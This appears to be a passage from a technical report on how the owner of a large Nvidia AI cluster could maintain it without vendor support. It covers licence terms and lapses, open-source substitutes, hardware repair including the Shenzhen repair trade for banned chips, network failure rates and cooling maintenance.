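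The owner also needs to protect the licence server itself. Nvidia ties each licence file to a particular server, so the owner can't count on loading the same file onto a replacement. The owner can link up to nine servers so that another takes over if one fails. On an isolated network, the owner must also keep the first licence file safe until it is installed, because Nvidia doesn't let customers download that file again.

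Nvidia also offers "node-locked" licences, which are stored in a file on the VM and need no server. They seem to be meant to last one year, since Nvidia lists it as a fault that some don't keep to a one-year limit. An owner preparing to be cut off is better off running its own licence server.

### How Nvidia can end a licence

Nvidia doesn't have to give notice when a paid licence reaches the end of its term. To end one early, it must give advance written notice and have a reason. It may end the licence if the customer's use of the software materially breaches the agreement, violates someone else's rights or breaks the law. It may also end the licence if, in its "reasonable judgment", it must do so to comply with laws and regulations. These grounds apply to perpetual licences too.

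A customer has 30 days to correct a fixable breach, or 5 days for a missed payment. The agreement gives no such period when Nvidia ends a licence to comply with the law, and it doesn't set a minimum length for the notice. If a new export rule required it, Nvidia could therefore end the licence of a customer that had paid in full and kept to the agreement, possibly within days.

Nvidia may also suspend the software while a payment from the customer or an authorised reseller is overdue. On a plain reading, an owner that had paid its reseller on time could still have its software suspended because the reseller hadn't paid Nvidia.

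After termination, the customer must immediately pay all remaining fees for the term, unless the cause is a breach that Nvidia failed to correct. A customer that Nvidia had cut off because of a new law could therefore be paying for software it was no longer allowed to use. The agreement does provide a refund of unused fees in some other cases, such as when a third party claims that a product infringes its patent and Nvidia ends the licence because it sees no reasonable alternative.

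Besides deleting the software, the customer must stop using any Nvidia intellectual property in models it derived from Nvidia's models. This clause could apply to an image classifier that the customer built by fine-tuning an Nvidia model. It doesn't cover a language model that the customer trained itself, and separate terms govern generative models.

An owner that secretly kept using the software after being told to stop would be taking a considerable risk. Nvidia can demand written confirmation that the customer has complied, and it can audit the customer for three years after the agreement ends. The agreement's cap on damages doesn't apply to a customer that breaks the limits of its licence. A company with assets in the United States would probably stop when told to.

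### Two subscriptions that lapse on the same day

Suppose a training company and a rental company each own 1,000 accelerators, and both let their AI Enterprise subscriptions lapse on 1 March 2027.

The training company builds its own models on bare metal with PyTorch and CUDA. A training run under way that morning continues at the same speed. The company has to stop using Run:ai, the self-hosted scheduler that assigns its jobs, and can no longer ask Nvidia for help under the subscription. Moving to another scheduler may take its engineers a few weeks. Unless they have already moved, they can start jobs by hand until then, which wastes some capacity but keeps the accelerators working.

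The rental company uses vGPU to divide each accelerator among four customers, which gives it 4,000 VMs. It gets its licences from Nvidia's server. A customer who starts a VM after the lapse gets 20 minutes of full performance. VMs already running will keep it for longer, but it's hard to say how much longer. Nvidia's seven-day period applies to a VM that has lost contact with the server, while here the server is still reachable but rejects renewals. Some VMs might slow down within a day. By 8 March, all 4,000 should be at idle speed, leaving the company with nothing useful to rent out.

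If Nvidia is willing to sell, the rental company can fix this in an afternoon for $4.5 million at list price. If Nvidia isn't, the company can use passthrough, which gives a whole accelerator to one VM and works with the ordinary driver, but it would then have room for only 1,000 customers, a quarter of the number it had before.

It could keep all 4,000 by using Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of the larger Nvidia accelerators that divides the chip itself into up to seven parts. Without vGPU, though, it would have to offer those parts in containers, which share one operating-system kernel, instead of separate VMs. Customers would be less well protected from one another, a serious drawback on a cluster that might also be losing its security fixes.

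Hosting its own licence server wouldn't have saved the rental company, because its subscription had ended. The server would have helped if Nvidia had instead closed the company's portal account halfway through a five-year subscription without ending the licence. With a recent licence file, the VMs could then have run for the remaining two and a half years.

### Open-source substitutes

An owner can replace most of the licensed tools with open-source software, and many large developers never adopt the licensed ones.

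| Licensed tool | Open-source substitute | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| NIM | vLLM, SGLang or the open version of Nvidia's Triton Inference Server | Nvidia's ready-made settings for each model |
| Run:ai | Slurm, or Kubernetes with KAI Scheduler or Kueue | A single control panel, and some weeks for the move |
| vGPU for Compute, for VMs | KVM with passthrough | Sharing one accelerator among several VMs |
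| vGPU for Compute, for containers | HAMi | Strong separation between users |
| Long-term software versions | PyTorch and public CUDA containers | Nvidia's fixes for old versions |

vLLM and Triton are both on OpenMetal's list of software that needs no AI Enterprise licence. OpenMetal's opinion isn't disinterested, since customers who save on licences have more to spend on hosting, but anyone can check this part of it by installing the programs.

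vGPU is the hardest to replace, because no open-source program divides an Nvidia data-centre accelerator among VMs as flexibly. It also needs a hypervisor, the program that runs the VMs. If that comes from a commercial vendor such as VMware, the owner has a second supplier whose licence can lapse. KVM is part of Linux and avoids this problem.

An owner that switches to open source may still use Nvidia's software. Nvidia develops Triton and KAI Scheduler, and in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm. But the open licences of all three programs let an owner keep, change and share its copies. If Nvidia stopped work on them, the owner could keep using them but would have to maintain them or find others who would.

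While the subscription lasts, Nvidia forbids customers to replace components of its licensed software with other software that implements the same Nvidia programming interfaces. Replacing all of NIM with vLLM is therefore legally safer than replacing parts of it. The owner can run both and compare their speed and output until its right to use NIM ends with the subscription.

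## Warranty cover, repairs and replacement parts

Accelerators, fans and power supplies wear out, unlike saved software. An owner with a support contract can exchange a failed part for a working one, often within days. If the vendor withdraws support, the owner has to find a replacement elsewhere, which is easy for a storage drive and very hard for an accelerator.

### From a failed accelerator to a working one

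If one of the eight accelerators in an H100 server stops responding during a training run, the owner first has to show that the accelerator is at fault, since a loose cable or a bad slot can cause the same symptoms. Nvidia asks for two log files in *RMA Process* (2023), its guide to returning plug-in data-centre cards. One comes from a script included with the driver, and the other from the Field Diagnostic, a separate program that tests the accelerator's calculations, data transfers and memory. If the accelerator passes, Nvidia wants evidence that the fault moves with it to another server. Nvidia refuses claims for faults that appear only when memory error correction is off.

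An owner could keep testing this way after a withdrawal, so it should save a copy of the Field Diagnostic with its frozen software.

The owner then opens a support case. Nvidia starts an RMA only after one of its engineers confirms that the owner has an active entitlement and that the part needs replacing. For its own DGX servers, Nvidia can ship the replacement before it gets the failed part back. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) gives the owner ten days from delivery to hand the failed part to the carrier. After that, Nvidia charges its list price for the replacement. The replacement may be refurbished, and it doesn't extend the support period. If Nvidia can't repair or replace the part, it refunds the price, which is little help if the owner can't buy another accelerator.

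If Nvidia withdrew during a repair, the effect on the owner would depend on which part was shipped first. A DGX owner that had already received its replacement would have a working part. But under the basic warranty on Nvidia's network equipment, the owner sends in the failed part and then waits for a replacement, so a withdrawal could leave the owner without either part.

Removing an accelerator for replacement takes two people and a lift that can hold 181 kilograms, according to Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module*. They first shut down the server, which leaves the other seven accelerators idle until the work is done. They then take out the power supplies, front fans and drives, and slide the section with the accelerators onto the lift. For four of the eight positions, they also remove an air duct. Finally, they fit a jig over the heat sink, loosen four screws with a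 torque screwdriver, and lift out the accelerator and heat sink as one part.

Lenovo reserves this job for trained technicians, but it doesn't involve any software or authorisation from Lenovo. An owner with the manual, the tools and some practice could do it alone.

Finally, the owner tests the repaired server. Nvidia (2025) recommends a stress test after any service on its DGX H100 and H200 servers. The standard test covers the accelerators, processors, memory and storage and takes about 20 minutes.

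### Support levels and response times

Nvidia sells two main levels of support. Business Standard provides technical help during local business hours, and Business Critical provides it around the clock. Nvidia publishes these times for its first response:

| Severity | Business Standard | Business Critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the customer's business has stopped | 4 business hours | 1 hour |
| 2: an important function has failed, with no workaround | 4 business hours | 2 hours |
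| 3: a problem the customer can work around | 1 business day | 4 business hours |
| 4: a minor problem | 2 business days | 1 business day |

These times cover only the reply, not the repair. One failed accelerator in a cluster of thousands would probably count as severity 3, because the owner can move the job to another server. An owner with Business Standard support might therefore wait a day for a reply, then spend another day or two on tests before Nvidia approved the RMA.

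Nvidia advertises next-business-day delivery of DGX parts, but under its 2023 terms it commits only to shipping the part by the next business day after approval. Owners can pay for replacement within four hours, which Nvidia supports from more than 50 service centres, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. Four-hour service isn't available everywhere, and an owner that moves its DGX servers to a site without it drops to the best level available there. Setting up on-site service at a new location can take eight weeks.

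Every new DGX server comes with three years of Business Standard support, according to a March 2026 datasheet from Nvidia. Buyers can choose an initial term of four or five years, and can renew when it ends. An owner worried that Nvidia might withdraw support has some reason to choose the longest term, since it then has a contract to enforce. But Nvidia excludes liability for lost profits and lost production, so an owner that was wrongly cut off might recover at most the cost of the servers, not the value of a delayed model.

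An owner can't always save money by buying support for only part of its cluster. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), a service that covers a customer's whole installation, requires the customer to buy support for every product in the package. Nvidia and the customer count the products every year, and Nvidia can inspect the site.

### Who owes the repair

The owner of a DGX server deals with Nvidia, which sells the whole machine. Owners of other companies' servers may have to go elsewhere for a new accelerator, even if they pay Nvidia for support. In *GPU Expert Support* (2025), Nvidia agrees to help these customers find the fault if they have Business Critical support, but they must get a replacement accelerator through the server maker. Enterprise Solution Support has the same replacement rule.

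The server maker's own warranty may not cover the accelerator either. Gigabyte's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* gives three years' cover on standard servers, but leaves GPUs to the original manufacturer's terms or to the purchase order. If an owner relied on the companies' standard documents, Nvidia could refer it to Gigabyte, and Gigabyte could refer it back to Nvidia's warranty. Gigabyte tells customers to start with the distributor that sold them the server, which would normally probably resolve the problem. It would be harder if one of the three companies had just stopped dealing with the owner. The purchase order should therefore state which company must replace a failed accelerator, how quickly, and for how many years.

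Without a support contract, an owner has a one-year standard warranty on switches, network adapters, cables and optical transceivers that covers only replacement, according to Nvidia's *References and Guidelines*. Industry sources in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, said that an Nvidia GPU normally has a three-year warranty and that Nvidia usually replaces a defective one.

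Consumer cards have weaker cover. Nvidia says that their warranty applies only to the original buyer and that the cards aren't intended for data centres. An owner that bought used cards as emergency replacements would therefore have no warranty on them.

### When the cover ends

A company that buys support from Nvidia can't transfer it, and the support may end when the hardware passes to a new owner. A developer that bought 1,000 working H100s from a bankrupt competitor would get the machines without the repair service, unless Nvidia agreed to a new contract. The same could happen to a company that moved its cluster into a subsidiary, so its lawyers should ask Nvidia before signing.

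Nvidia also eventually stops offering support for each product, typically five years after the last day customers can order it. If that day were 1 January 2027 for a server, support would normally end on 1 January 2032. An owner that bought the server in January 2025 could have up to seven years of support if it kept renewing.

Under its 2025 terms for GPU Expert Support and Enterprise Solution Support, Nvidia doesn't have to renew a service it no longer offers. It can also suspend either service over a late payment, as it can with its software.

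An owner that lets its support lapse and wants it back after something breaks must pay for the months it missed as well as the new period, and possibly a reinstatement fee. After an 18-month gap, for example, a one-year renewal would cost at least two and a half years of fees at current rates. Renewing may still be worth the price if many parts have failed, but the terms allow it only if support is available at the time.

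### Which parts an owner can get elsewhere

Owners can replace many parts of an AI server themselves. Nvidia's manual for the DGX H100 and H200 lists 14 of these parts, including fans, power supplies, storage drives, ordinary memory modules and network cards, but not accelerators. Some of the work is simple but leaves little room for error. For instance, a technician has 30 seconds to exchange a fan module before the server risks overheating.

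Nvidia tells owners to use only replacement parts it supplies. An owner that Nvidia had already cut off would have little reason to comply, since it would have no support left to lose. Its ability to replace a part would then depend on whether another company makes one that fits.

| Part | Where an owner could look after a withdrawal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drives and memory modules | Several manufacturers and ordinary dealers | The server may accept only certain models |
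| Fans and power supplies | The companies that make them for Nvidia or the server maker; used servers | Size, connectors and firmware must match |
| Network cards | Dealers and used servers | Few alternatives if the network uses Nvidia's own features |
| Processor boards | The server maker or used servers | They fit only one family of servers |
| Accelerators and their baseboards | Used servers, unsold stock or repair workshops | Nvidia is the only source of new ones |
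| Memory stacks inside an accelerator | In practice, nowhere | They share a package with the processor |

The baseboard is the circuit board that holds and connects the eight accelerators. If it fails, all eight can become unusable, even if the accelerators themselves still work. For the A100, Dell instructs technicians to replace the whole board without removing the accelerators from it. An owner cut off from its vendors would therefore need a complete spare board to replace a cracked one, or someone able to move the eight accelerators onto a bare board.

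Instructions from Lenovo and Dell show that owners can replace accelerators on H100 boards one at a time. An owner can therefore make one working server from two with different faults. If the first has a broken baseboard and the second has two dead accelerators, the owner can move two working accelerators from the first to the second. Engineers call this cannibalisation. It lets an owner keep some servers complete without buying anything, though the cluster shrinks each time.

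An owner can't replace the memory in an H100, even with spare parts, because the memory stacks share the processor's package and attaching them takes specialised factory equipment. On a consumer graphics card, the memory chips sit separately on the board, so a skilled technician can remove a bad one and solder on another. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the stacked memory that accelerators like the H100 use.

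Liquid-cooled servers also need special tools. Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* lists service kits that a technician needs to work on the accelerators in one liquid-cooled model. The main kits are reusable, and Lenovo recommends keeping them at the site. The list also includes kits of putty pads, which an owner would probably use up. An owner should order both in advance, since missing pads could delay a repair as much as a missing accelerator.

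### What changes when the product is a rack

In newer systems, technicians often exchange a whole tray. Nvidia builds its GB200 rack from 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two processors, and nine trays of NVLink switches. In its service manual for the system, Nvidia (2025) lists only three parts that customers can replace themselves: power supplies, the modules that manage them, and storage drives. It gives no procedure for replacing an accelerator and tells owners to contact the company about anything else.

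To replace even a failed drive, the owner has to shut down the tray, which idles four accelerators, or about 6 percent of the rack. A technician can swap a power supply while the rack keeps running, because the remaining supplies are enough to power it.

Other companies that sell these racks also restrict who may work on them. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for the GB300 rack allow only trained technicians to replace the NVLink switch trays, coolant manifolds and power shelves.

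Taking parts from one broken machine to repair another is harder with a GB200 rack than with separate H100 servers. Suppose one accelerator fails in each of two GB200 trays, and the owner can't get a replacement. If neither tray will run with three accelerators, the owner loses the use of all eight, unless a workshop can move boards between the trays. The owner of two H100 servers with the same faults could move one accelerator and have a complete server again. Spares for the rack also cost more, because the smallest spare that an owner could install without opening a tray is a whole tray, with four accelerators.

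According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, a GB300 compute tray takes about 100 minutes to assemble, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin design cuts assembly and servicing time 18-fold, which would bring assembly to less than six minutes. Nvidia describes the new trays as free of cables, hoses and fans, so fewer parts can come loose. Technicians can also service the NVLink switch trays without stopping the rack.

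This should help an owner who keeps spare trays, because its own staff could probably swap them quickly, but it doesn't make the removed tray any easier to repair. A Vera Rubin owner would therefore lose less time to each fault while Nvidia supplied replacements. If Nvidia withdrew, the owner could run out of usable trays even though many accelerators in the broken ones still worked.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

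China has the best-known example of owners repairing Nvidia accelerators without Nvidia's help. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there. But it isn't illegal in China to buy, sell or repair them, and smugglers have kept bringing them in.

Reuters found two companies in Shenzhen that repair these accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s. The companies estimated that about a dozen firms offered the service. One of the two had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company for the work, which was repairing up to 500 accelerators a month by July 2025. The new company has a test room that can hold 256 servers, where it recreates customers' data-centre conditions to test its repairs. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400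 to $2,800) per accelerator, depending on the fault.

The other company had rented out GPUs until early 2025. It said it could repair up to 200 GPUs a month, for about 10 percent of each one's original price. Both companies are anonymous and reported their own maximum capacity. If those figures are accurate, the two could repair 8,400 accelerators a year between them.

The work includes testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. BNN Bloomberg doesn't explain how the companies fix memory faults in H100s. The companies may be able to repair the surrounding electronics or take a working package from a dead card, and they may also have to turn some customers away.

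Demand for repairs grew because the accelerators had run around the clock for years. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. The legal alternative at the time was the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for China. An eight-accelerator H20 server was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or 125,000 yuan per accelerator. At the first firm's prices, repairing an H100 cost no more than 16 percent of that per-accelerator price, and the customer kept a chip better suited to training large models.

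Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its authorised partners can provide the service and support that customers need. It called using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a motive to say so, because it wants customers to buy from it and lawmakers to believe that smuggled chips are of little use.

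The statement is wrong if taken literally. Owners in China ran A100s and H100s for years without Nvidia's support, and enough of them paid for repairs to keep several firms busy. A repair that costs a tenth of the GPU's original price makes economic sense even if it lasts only a year or two.

But the trade doesn't show that an owner can do without Nvidia. Reuters gave no success rate, so the firms may have failed to fix many of the accelerators they received, and it's unclear how long the repaired ones lasted. Repairers also need parts. If they take them from dead accelerators, the supply depends on China's large stock of smuggled chips, and an isolated owner in another country might not find enough. A workshop also can't write signed firmware to fix a design fault.

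The evidence also comes from the A100 and H100, which owners can remove from a server one at a time. By mid-2025, buyers in China were turning to the B200, and a server with eight of them cost more than 3 million yuan. Reuters' account doesn't establish whether the same firms could repair B200s, let alone a GB200 tray.

The Shenzhen repair trade is good evidence that some failed H100s could still be repaired after a withdrawal, but weak evidence that a new rack could be. The trade also took years of bans, a large stock of ageing chips and a city full of electronics workshops to develop, so a similar one is unlikely to appear elsewhere within months of a withdrawal.

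### Independent maintenance and self-repair

Outside China, companies such as Park Place Technologies and Service Express maintain other companies' servers, storage and network equipment. They mostly take on machines whose original warranty has ended, and they keep stocks of used parts. An owner whose vendors had withdrawn support could hire one to replace power supplies, drives and processor boards. Accelerators would be harder to replace, because an independent company has to find used ones or buy them from someone who can still deal with Nvidia. If a government had ordered the vendors to withdraw support, an independent company under the same government might have to refuse the work too.

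An owner can lose its existing cover by using an outside repairer. Nvidia's 2023 terms for DGX servers exclude damage from repairs by anyone except Nvidia or its authorised representatives. An owner may exchange easily removable parts, but Nvidia's support is void if the owner removes or tampers with the original case during its own repairs. Gigabyte can refuse warranty service or charge extra if unauthorised disassembly caused the damage.

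An owner's technicians therefore have few chances to practise the hardest repairs before they have to do them without help. Lenovo's *SXM5 GPU board assembly replacement (trained technician only)* allows only technicians certified by Lenovo's service organisation to work on the baseboard that holds the accelerators. An owner could ask to have its own staff certified, or buy an old, out-of-warranty server for them to take apart. For a cluster of thousands of accelerators, the cost would be small compared with the damage a beginner could do to a working baseboard.

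Owners that want to do more for themselves can buy DGX spares through distributors and manage the stock on their own site. If a spare ships during the last 90 days of the server's support period, it gets 90 days of cover. According to Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services*, the company also sells an extended warranty for its network adapters and cables that covers replacement hardware but not software support. These products suit an owner with good technicians, but the owner still depends on Nvidia for the parts.

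A large developer could go further and run its own electronics workshop. The first Shenzhen firm's history suggests that people who can repair gaming cards can learn to repair some AI accelerators, so the skills aren't unique to Nvidia. The workshop would also need broken accelerators for parts, and an owner that returns every failed unit under RMA has none. Some customers can pay for Nvidia's media retention service, which lets them keep failed components that may hold sensitive data. Those components might supply the workshop's first parts, but the service is meant to protect data and covers only the components that Nvidia selects.

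## Maintaining the network and the cooling

An owner that can repair its accelerators still has to keep them connected and cool. A fault in the network or the cooling can idle thousands of working accelerators. But the owner has a wider choice of suppliers for this equipment, because ordinary data centres use much of it too.

### How data crosses the network

When a training program sends data to an accelerator in another server, the data goes to a network card, which divides it into packets. An optical transceiver, a small plug-in module, turns the card's electrical signals into light. A fibre carries the light to a switch, where another transceiver turns the light back into electrical signals. Over a few metres, a copper cable can replace the fibre and both transceivers. The switch reads each packet's address and forwards the packet, often through one or two more switches, to the receiving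 server.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters. Its example design connects up to 131,072 accelerators through eight parallel networks. By the paper's port counts, the design needs 6,144 switches and about two million links.

Software determines which path packets take through the network. On Ethernet, the switches normally work out routes from information they exchange with their neighbours. On InfiniBand, the other main kind of AI network, a central program called the subnet manager assigns each device an address and sets the forwarding routes in every switch. OpenAI and Microsoft have turned off automatic routing in their Ethernet switches. They load fixed routes when they install a switch, and the network cards choose among those routes.

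### Which network software needs a licence

Most data-centre switches should keep forwarding traffic after a licence or support contract ends. Nvidia's switch software, Cumulus Linux, was an exception before version 4.4, when a switch couldn't use its ports without a licence key. According to Nvidia's *Licensing in Cumulus Linux 4.4 and Later*, the ports now work without a key, although customers must still buy the software, with support, for each switch. Nvidia's *Cumulus Linux End User License Agreement* makes the licence revocable and non-transferable. If Nvidia revoked it, the owner would lose the right to run the software, but the switches would keep working.

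Spectrum-X, the version of Ethernet used in Colossus, adds functions that spread traffic over several paths and control congestion. According to a reply in *Subscription license required to enable RoCE Extensions on Spectrum-X?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, these functions need no extra licence key if the owner has the right switches, cards and software, though Nvidia might still include a subscription in a particular deal. A forum reply doesn't bind Nvidia, so a buyer should get the same answer in its contract.

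Other companies' licence terms vary. Cisco calls the licences for its NX-OS switch software "honor based", and all features keep working after the licences expire. Arista's *EOS Platform Licensing* offers perpetual licences for each switch. But Extreme Networks sells a switch with only four of its twelve 100-gigabit ports enabled, and the customer needs licences for the rest. Its owner should install those licences and save copies before losing contact with the maker.

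Nvidia sells UFM, its management program for InfiniBand, by subscription for one, three or five years. UFM keeps running for two months after the subscription ends, then enters a limited mode that blocks its web page and the interfaces other programs use to control it. Nvidia doesn't list routing among the blocked functions, but it doesn't promise that routing will continue. In the forum thread *Comparing SM (Subnet Manager) features on MQM8700 IB Switch and on UFM*, Poshan asked what would happen to the network after the licence expired, but the thread closed without an answer.

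If the subnet manager did stop, the switches would normally keep using their existing routes. But if a server then restarted or a link failed, nothing would assign a new address or route. UFM relies on OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager that an owner can run without UFM or another licence. A reply in Poshan's thread described OpenSM on an ordinary server as suited to clusters of up to a few hundred machines, so the owner of a larger cluster should test it before the UFM subscription ends. The owner should also back up the UFM licence file, because Nvidia allows a first installation only 30 days without one.

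A rack can probably carry NVLink traffic without NMX-M, the NVLink manager that Nvidia licenses per GPU, because the software that sets up the links runs on the rack's own switches. An owner can test this by turning NMX-M off for a day and then restarting a rack.

### How often links and transceivers fail

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's clusters, 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and switches failed each month, as did 0.051 percent of those switches. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 links would have about 57 link failures a month, or 680 a year. The owner would probably need fewer new parts than that, since technicians can fix some links by cleaning or restarting them. Newer and faster transceivers may fail at a different rate.

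During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 accelerators, Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions. Switches and cables caused 35 of them and network cards caused another 7, according to the company's breakdown, which Lockwood reproduces. That is about one network interruption every 31 hours. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with equally reliable parts, all working on one job, would have one about every five hours.

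Networks cause a minority of training failures at other companies too, far fewer than accelerators do. *SHIFT* (2025) cites Alibaba's figure of 15.8 percent, with 9.1 percent from network cards and 6.7 percent from optics. Microsoft's Azure attributed 8.3 percent of failures in its InfiniBand clusters to the network.

Links also "flap", or drop out briefly and come back. Flaps are far more common than permanent failures. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) uses a worst-case estimate, based on real clusters, of 10 flaps a minute for a cluster of about 64,000 accelerators. One cause is dust in the light's path inside a plug-in transceiver.

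The repair is often simple, but finding the fault can take longer. On the cluster described in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), engineers had to run communication tests to identify faulty AMD network cards. They then restarted the card or its port, or cleaned or replaced the transceiver. An owner's technicians can do all of this without the vendor if they have cleaning kits and spares. At Alibaba's failure rate, 2,000 spare transceivers would last the 100,000-link cluster almost three years, even if every failure used one.

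Newer switches may make these repairs harder. With co-packaged optics, the maker builds the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip, so the owner can't unplug a faulty part. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) cites results from Meta in which links with co-packaged optics ran about five times longer between failures than links with plug-in transceivers. An owner who expects to lose vendor support has to weigh that reliability against the cost of a spare switch, unless the optics have spare channels built in.

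### How one bad link slows a training job

A large training job usually runs in steps. In each step, every accelerator works on its share of the data and exchanges results with others, and the job can't continue until the slowest exchange finishes. If one link loses packets, accelerators across the cluster wait while the network card resends the lost packets. If the link stays down too long, the connection fails, the program crashes, and the operator restarts it from the last saved copy. A job on 50,000 accelerators that saves its progress once an hour loses an average of half an hour of work per crash, or 25,000 accelerator-hours.

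The delay depends heavily on how quickly the network avoids the bad link. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* reports a simulation of 256,000 accelerators in which the slowest exchanges took 53 percent longer when recovery took 100 milliseconds, and 260 percent longer when it took 300 milliseconds. The simulation used the worst-case flap rate, which real clusters reach only a small part of the time.

OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia developed MRC, a network protocol designed to recover faster from failures. A network card using MRC spreads each transfer over 100 or more paths. When a packet is lost, the card stops using the path it took, resends the packet on another and tests the old path in the background.

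Araujo and colleagues describe a training job on 50,000 accelerators in which one switch transceiver repeatedly dropped its four links. Three of those links led to servers in the job. These were only about 1 in 4,000 of the job's servers, but the whole job ran about 25 percent slower for a minute before recovering without a crash. In a 75,000-accelerator job, engineers had to restart switches in the upper layer four times. In the restart that the paper describes in detail, the switch was back in about two minutes and the job was not affected.

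This makes repairs less urgent, so OpenAI's engineers now leave flapping links between switches in service and give them a low priority for repair. An owner short of parts could do the same and save its spares for the links between switches and servers, which have fewer alternatives. MRC can't keep a job running if the transceiver on a network card drops out, because all the card's links pass through it, though the engineers call such events rare.

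These results come from the developers of MRC, who didn't have a large cluster on which to compare it directly with conventional Ethernet. An owner without MRC should expect more crashes from the same number of faults.

### InfiniBand and Ethernet suppliers

An owner with an InfiniBand network depends mainly on Nvidia, which bought the leading maker, Mellanox, in 2020. If Nvidia withdrew, the owner would have to rely on spares and used equipment or change to Ethernet. Some of Nvidia's network cards work with both, so the owner might be able to keep its cards and replace only the switches and some cables and transceivers. That would still be a big project, with new routes and weeks of testing.

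Ethernet gives the owner more choice. The clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe use network cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Their switches contain either Nvidia or Broadcom chips, and one of the largest clusters has both kinds. An owner can also change a switch's software without replacing the switch. MRC runs on Nvidia switches with either Cumulus or SONiC, an open-source operating system, so an owner that lost its right to use Cumulus could move to SONiC.

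An owner that relies on one company's additions to Ethernet has less choice. A Broadcom-based switch could carry ordinary traffic in a Spectrum-X network, but it might not work with Nvidia's congestion control. MRC is a safer basis for a mixed network because its specification is open, though the network cards still have to support it. Before a vendor withdraws, an owner should connect a few of another company's switches to its network and run a real job across them.

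### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled cluster, each accelerator has a cold plate on top, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Coolant flowing through the channels absorbs the chip's heat and passes it to the building's water in the coolant distribution unit, where thin metal plates keep the two liquids apart. The building's water flows to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. At many sites, a separate stream of water carries the heat from the chiller to a cooling tower, which releases it into the outside air, mostly by evaporation.

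Some sites use larger coolant distribution units than Colossus does, each serving several racks. The model described in Trane's *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Coolant Distribution Unit* (2025) removes up to 1,350 kilowatts of heat, enough for ten racks that use 130 kilowatts each. Its two pumps can alternate or run together. Up to four units can work as a group, and a spare starts automatically if another stops.

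The cooling unit's controls are inside its cabinet. If the units in a group lose contact with one another, each keeps running on its last settings, and a technician can operate the pumps and valves by hand. The cooling should therefore keep working even if Trane stops providing support. Trane provides some of the unit's passwords separately from the manual, so the owner should store them where its own technicians can find them.

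### The routine work and who does it

Trane schedules service 3, 6 and 12 months after the unit first starts, and twice a year after that. Its checklists contain these main jobs:

| Checklist | Work on the coolant distribution unit |
|---|---|
| Quarterly | Test a coolant sample; check the filters, valves, sensors, pump current and wiring; look for leaks; check whether the firmware needs an update |
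| Every six months | Switch from one pump to the other; turn a unit off to test its backup; test the leak detector and remote control |
| Yearly | Run the pumps and the building-water valve at full output; check the drain valves; tighten cables; record running hours |
| Every two years | Drain and replace the coolant if necessary |

Trane has a list of quarterly checks but plans only two visits a year after the first year, so the owner's staff may have to do the checks in between. Under the lists, technicians check the joints for leaks rather than replacing seals on a fixed date.

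An owner can do some maintenance alone, such as changing a filter. A technician stops one pump and leaves the other running so that the racks stay cool throughout, then closes two valves and drains the filter housing. Next, the technician loosens a clamp with a 16-millimetre wrench, catches about four litres of coolant, pulls out the filter, and washes or replaces it.

The coolant needs more specialised attention because its chemistry changes with age. Motivair, a maker of cooling equipment, recommends regular tests for contamination and chemical imbalance. Particles that get past the filters can block the cold plates, which makes the chips run hotter. An owner can send samples to a laboratory for testing. Owners also have some choice of coolant. DCD's *Castrol ON PG25 cooling fluids validated for NVIDIA AI factory* describes one that Castrol, a large lubricants company, supplies for Nvidia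 systems. Before changing suppliers, an owner should check that the new coolant is compatible with every metal and seal in the loop.

Chillers need more frequent checks. *Cooling System Maintenance*, a vendor's guide, recommends a basic look every day, flow checks every week and a full inspection and cleaning every year. The advice is in the vendor's commercial interest, but a daily look takes little time. Trane notes that technicians who handle refrigerants in the United States need federal certification, so an owner can't assign that work to server technicians who lack it.

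This routine work doesn't require the original maker's staff. The University of Georgia's *FMD Preventive Maintenance Handbook* lists tasks for the university's own maintenance shop, including quarterly work on heating and cooling equipment. A company with a large cluster could employ a similar team or hire a local contractor.

Repairs to the coolant distribution unit can be harder, and the owner may not know who made it. Cooltera's *Neptune DWC RM100 in-rack Coolant Distribution Unit* covers a unit that Lenovo sells under its own Neptune brand. Fujitsu distributes a manual for a unit made by Asetek. Asetek divides the unit into packages that the owner can detach and ship back for repair or replacement. If Asetek withdrew, the owner would need spare packages or a workshop that could repair the old ones. The owner might still get help from Asetek if only Fujitsu withdrew, so it should find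 out the maker's name in advance.

### When a cooling loop stops

If one accelerator fails in a cluster of 100,000, the cluster loses 0.001 percent of its computing power, though the failure may also interrupt a job. If a coolant distribution unit that serves ten 72-accelerator racks fails and has no backup, the cluster loses 720 accelerators. If the chillers for one of the four halls at Colossus fail, about 25,000 accelerators lose their cooling at once.

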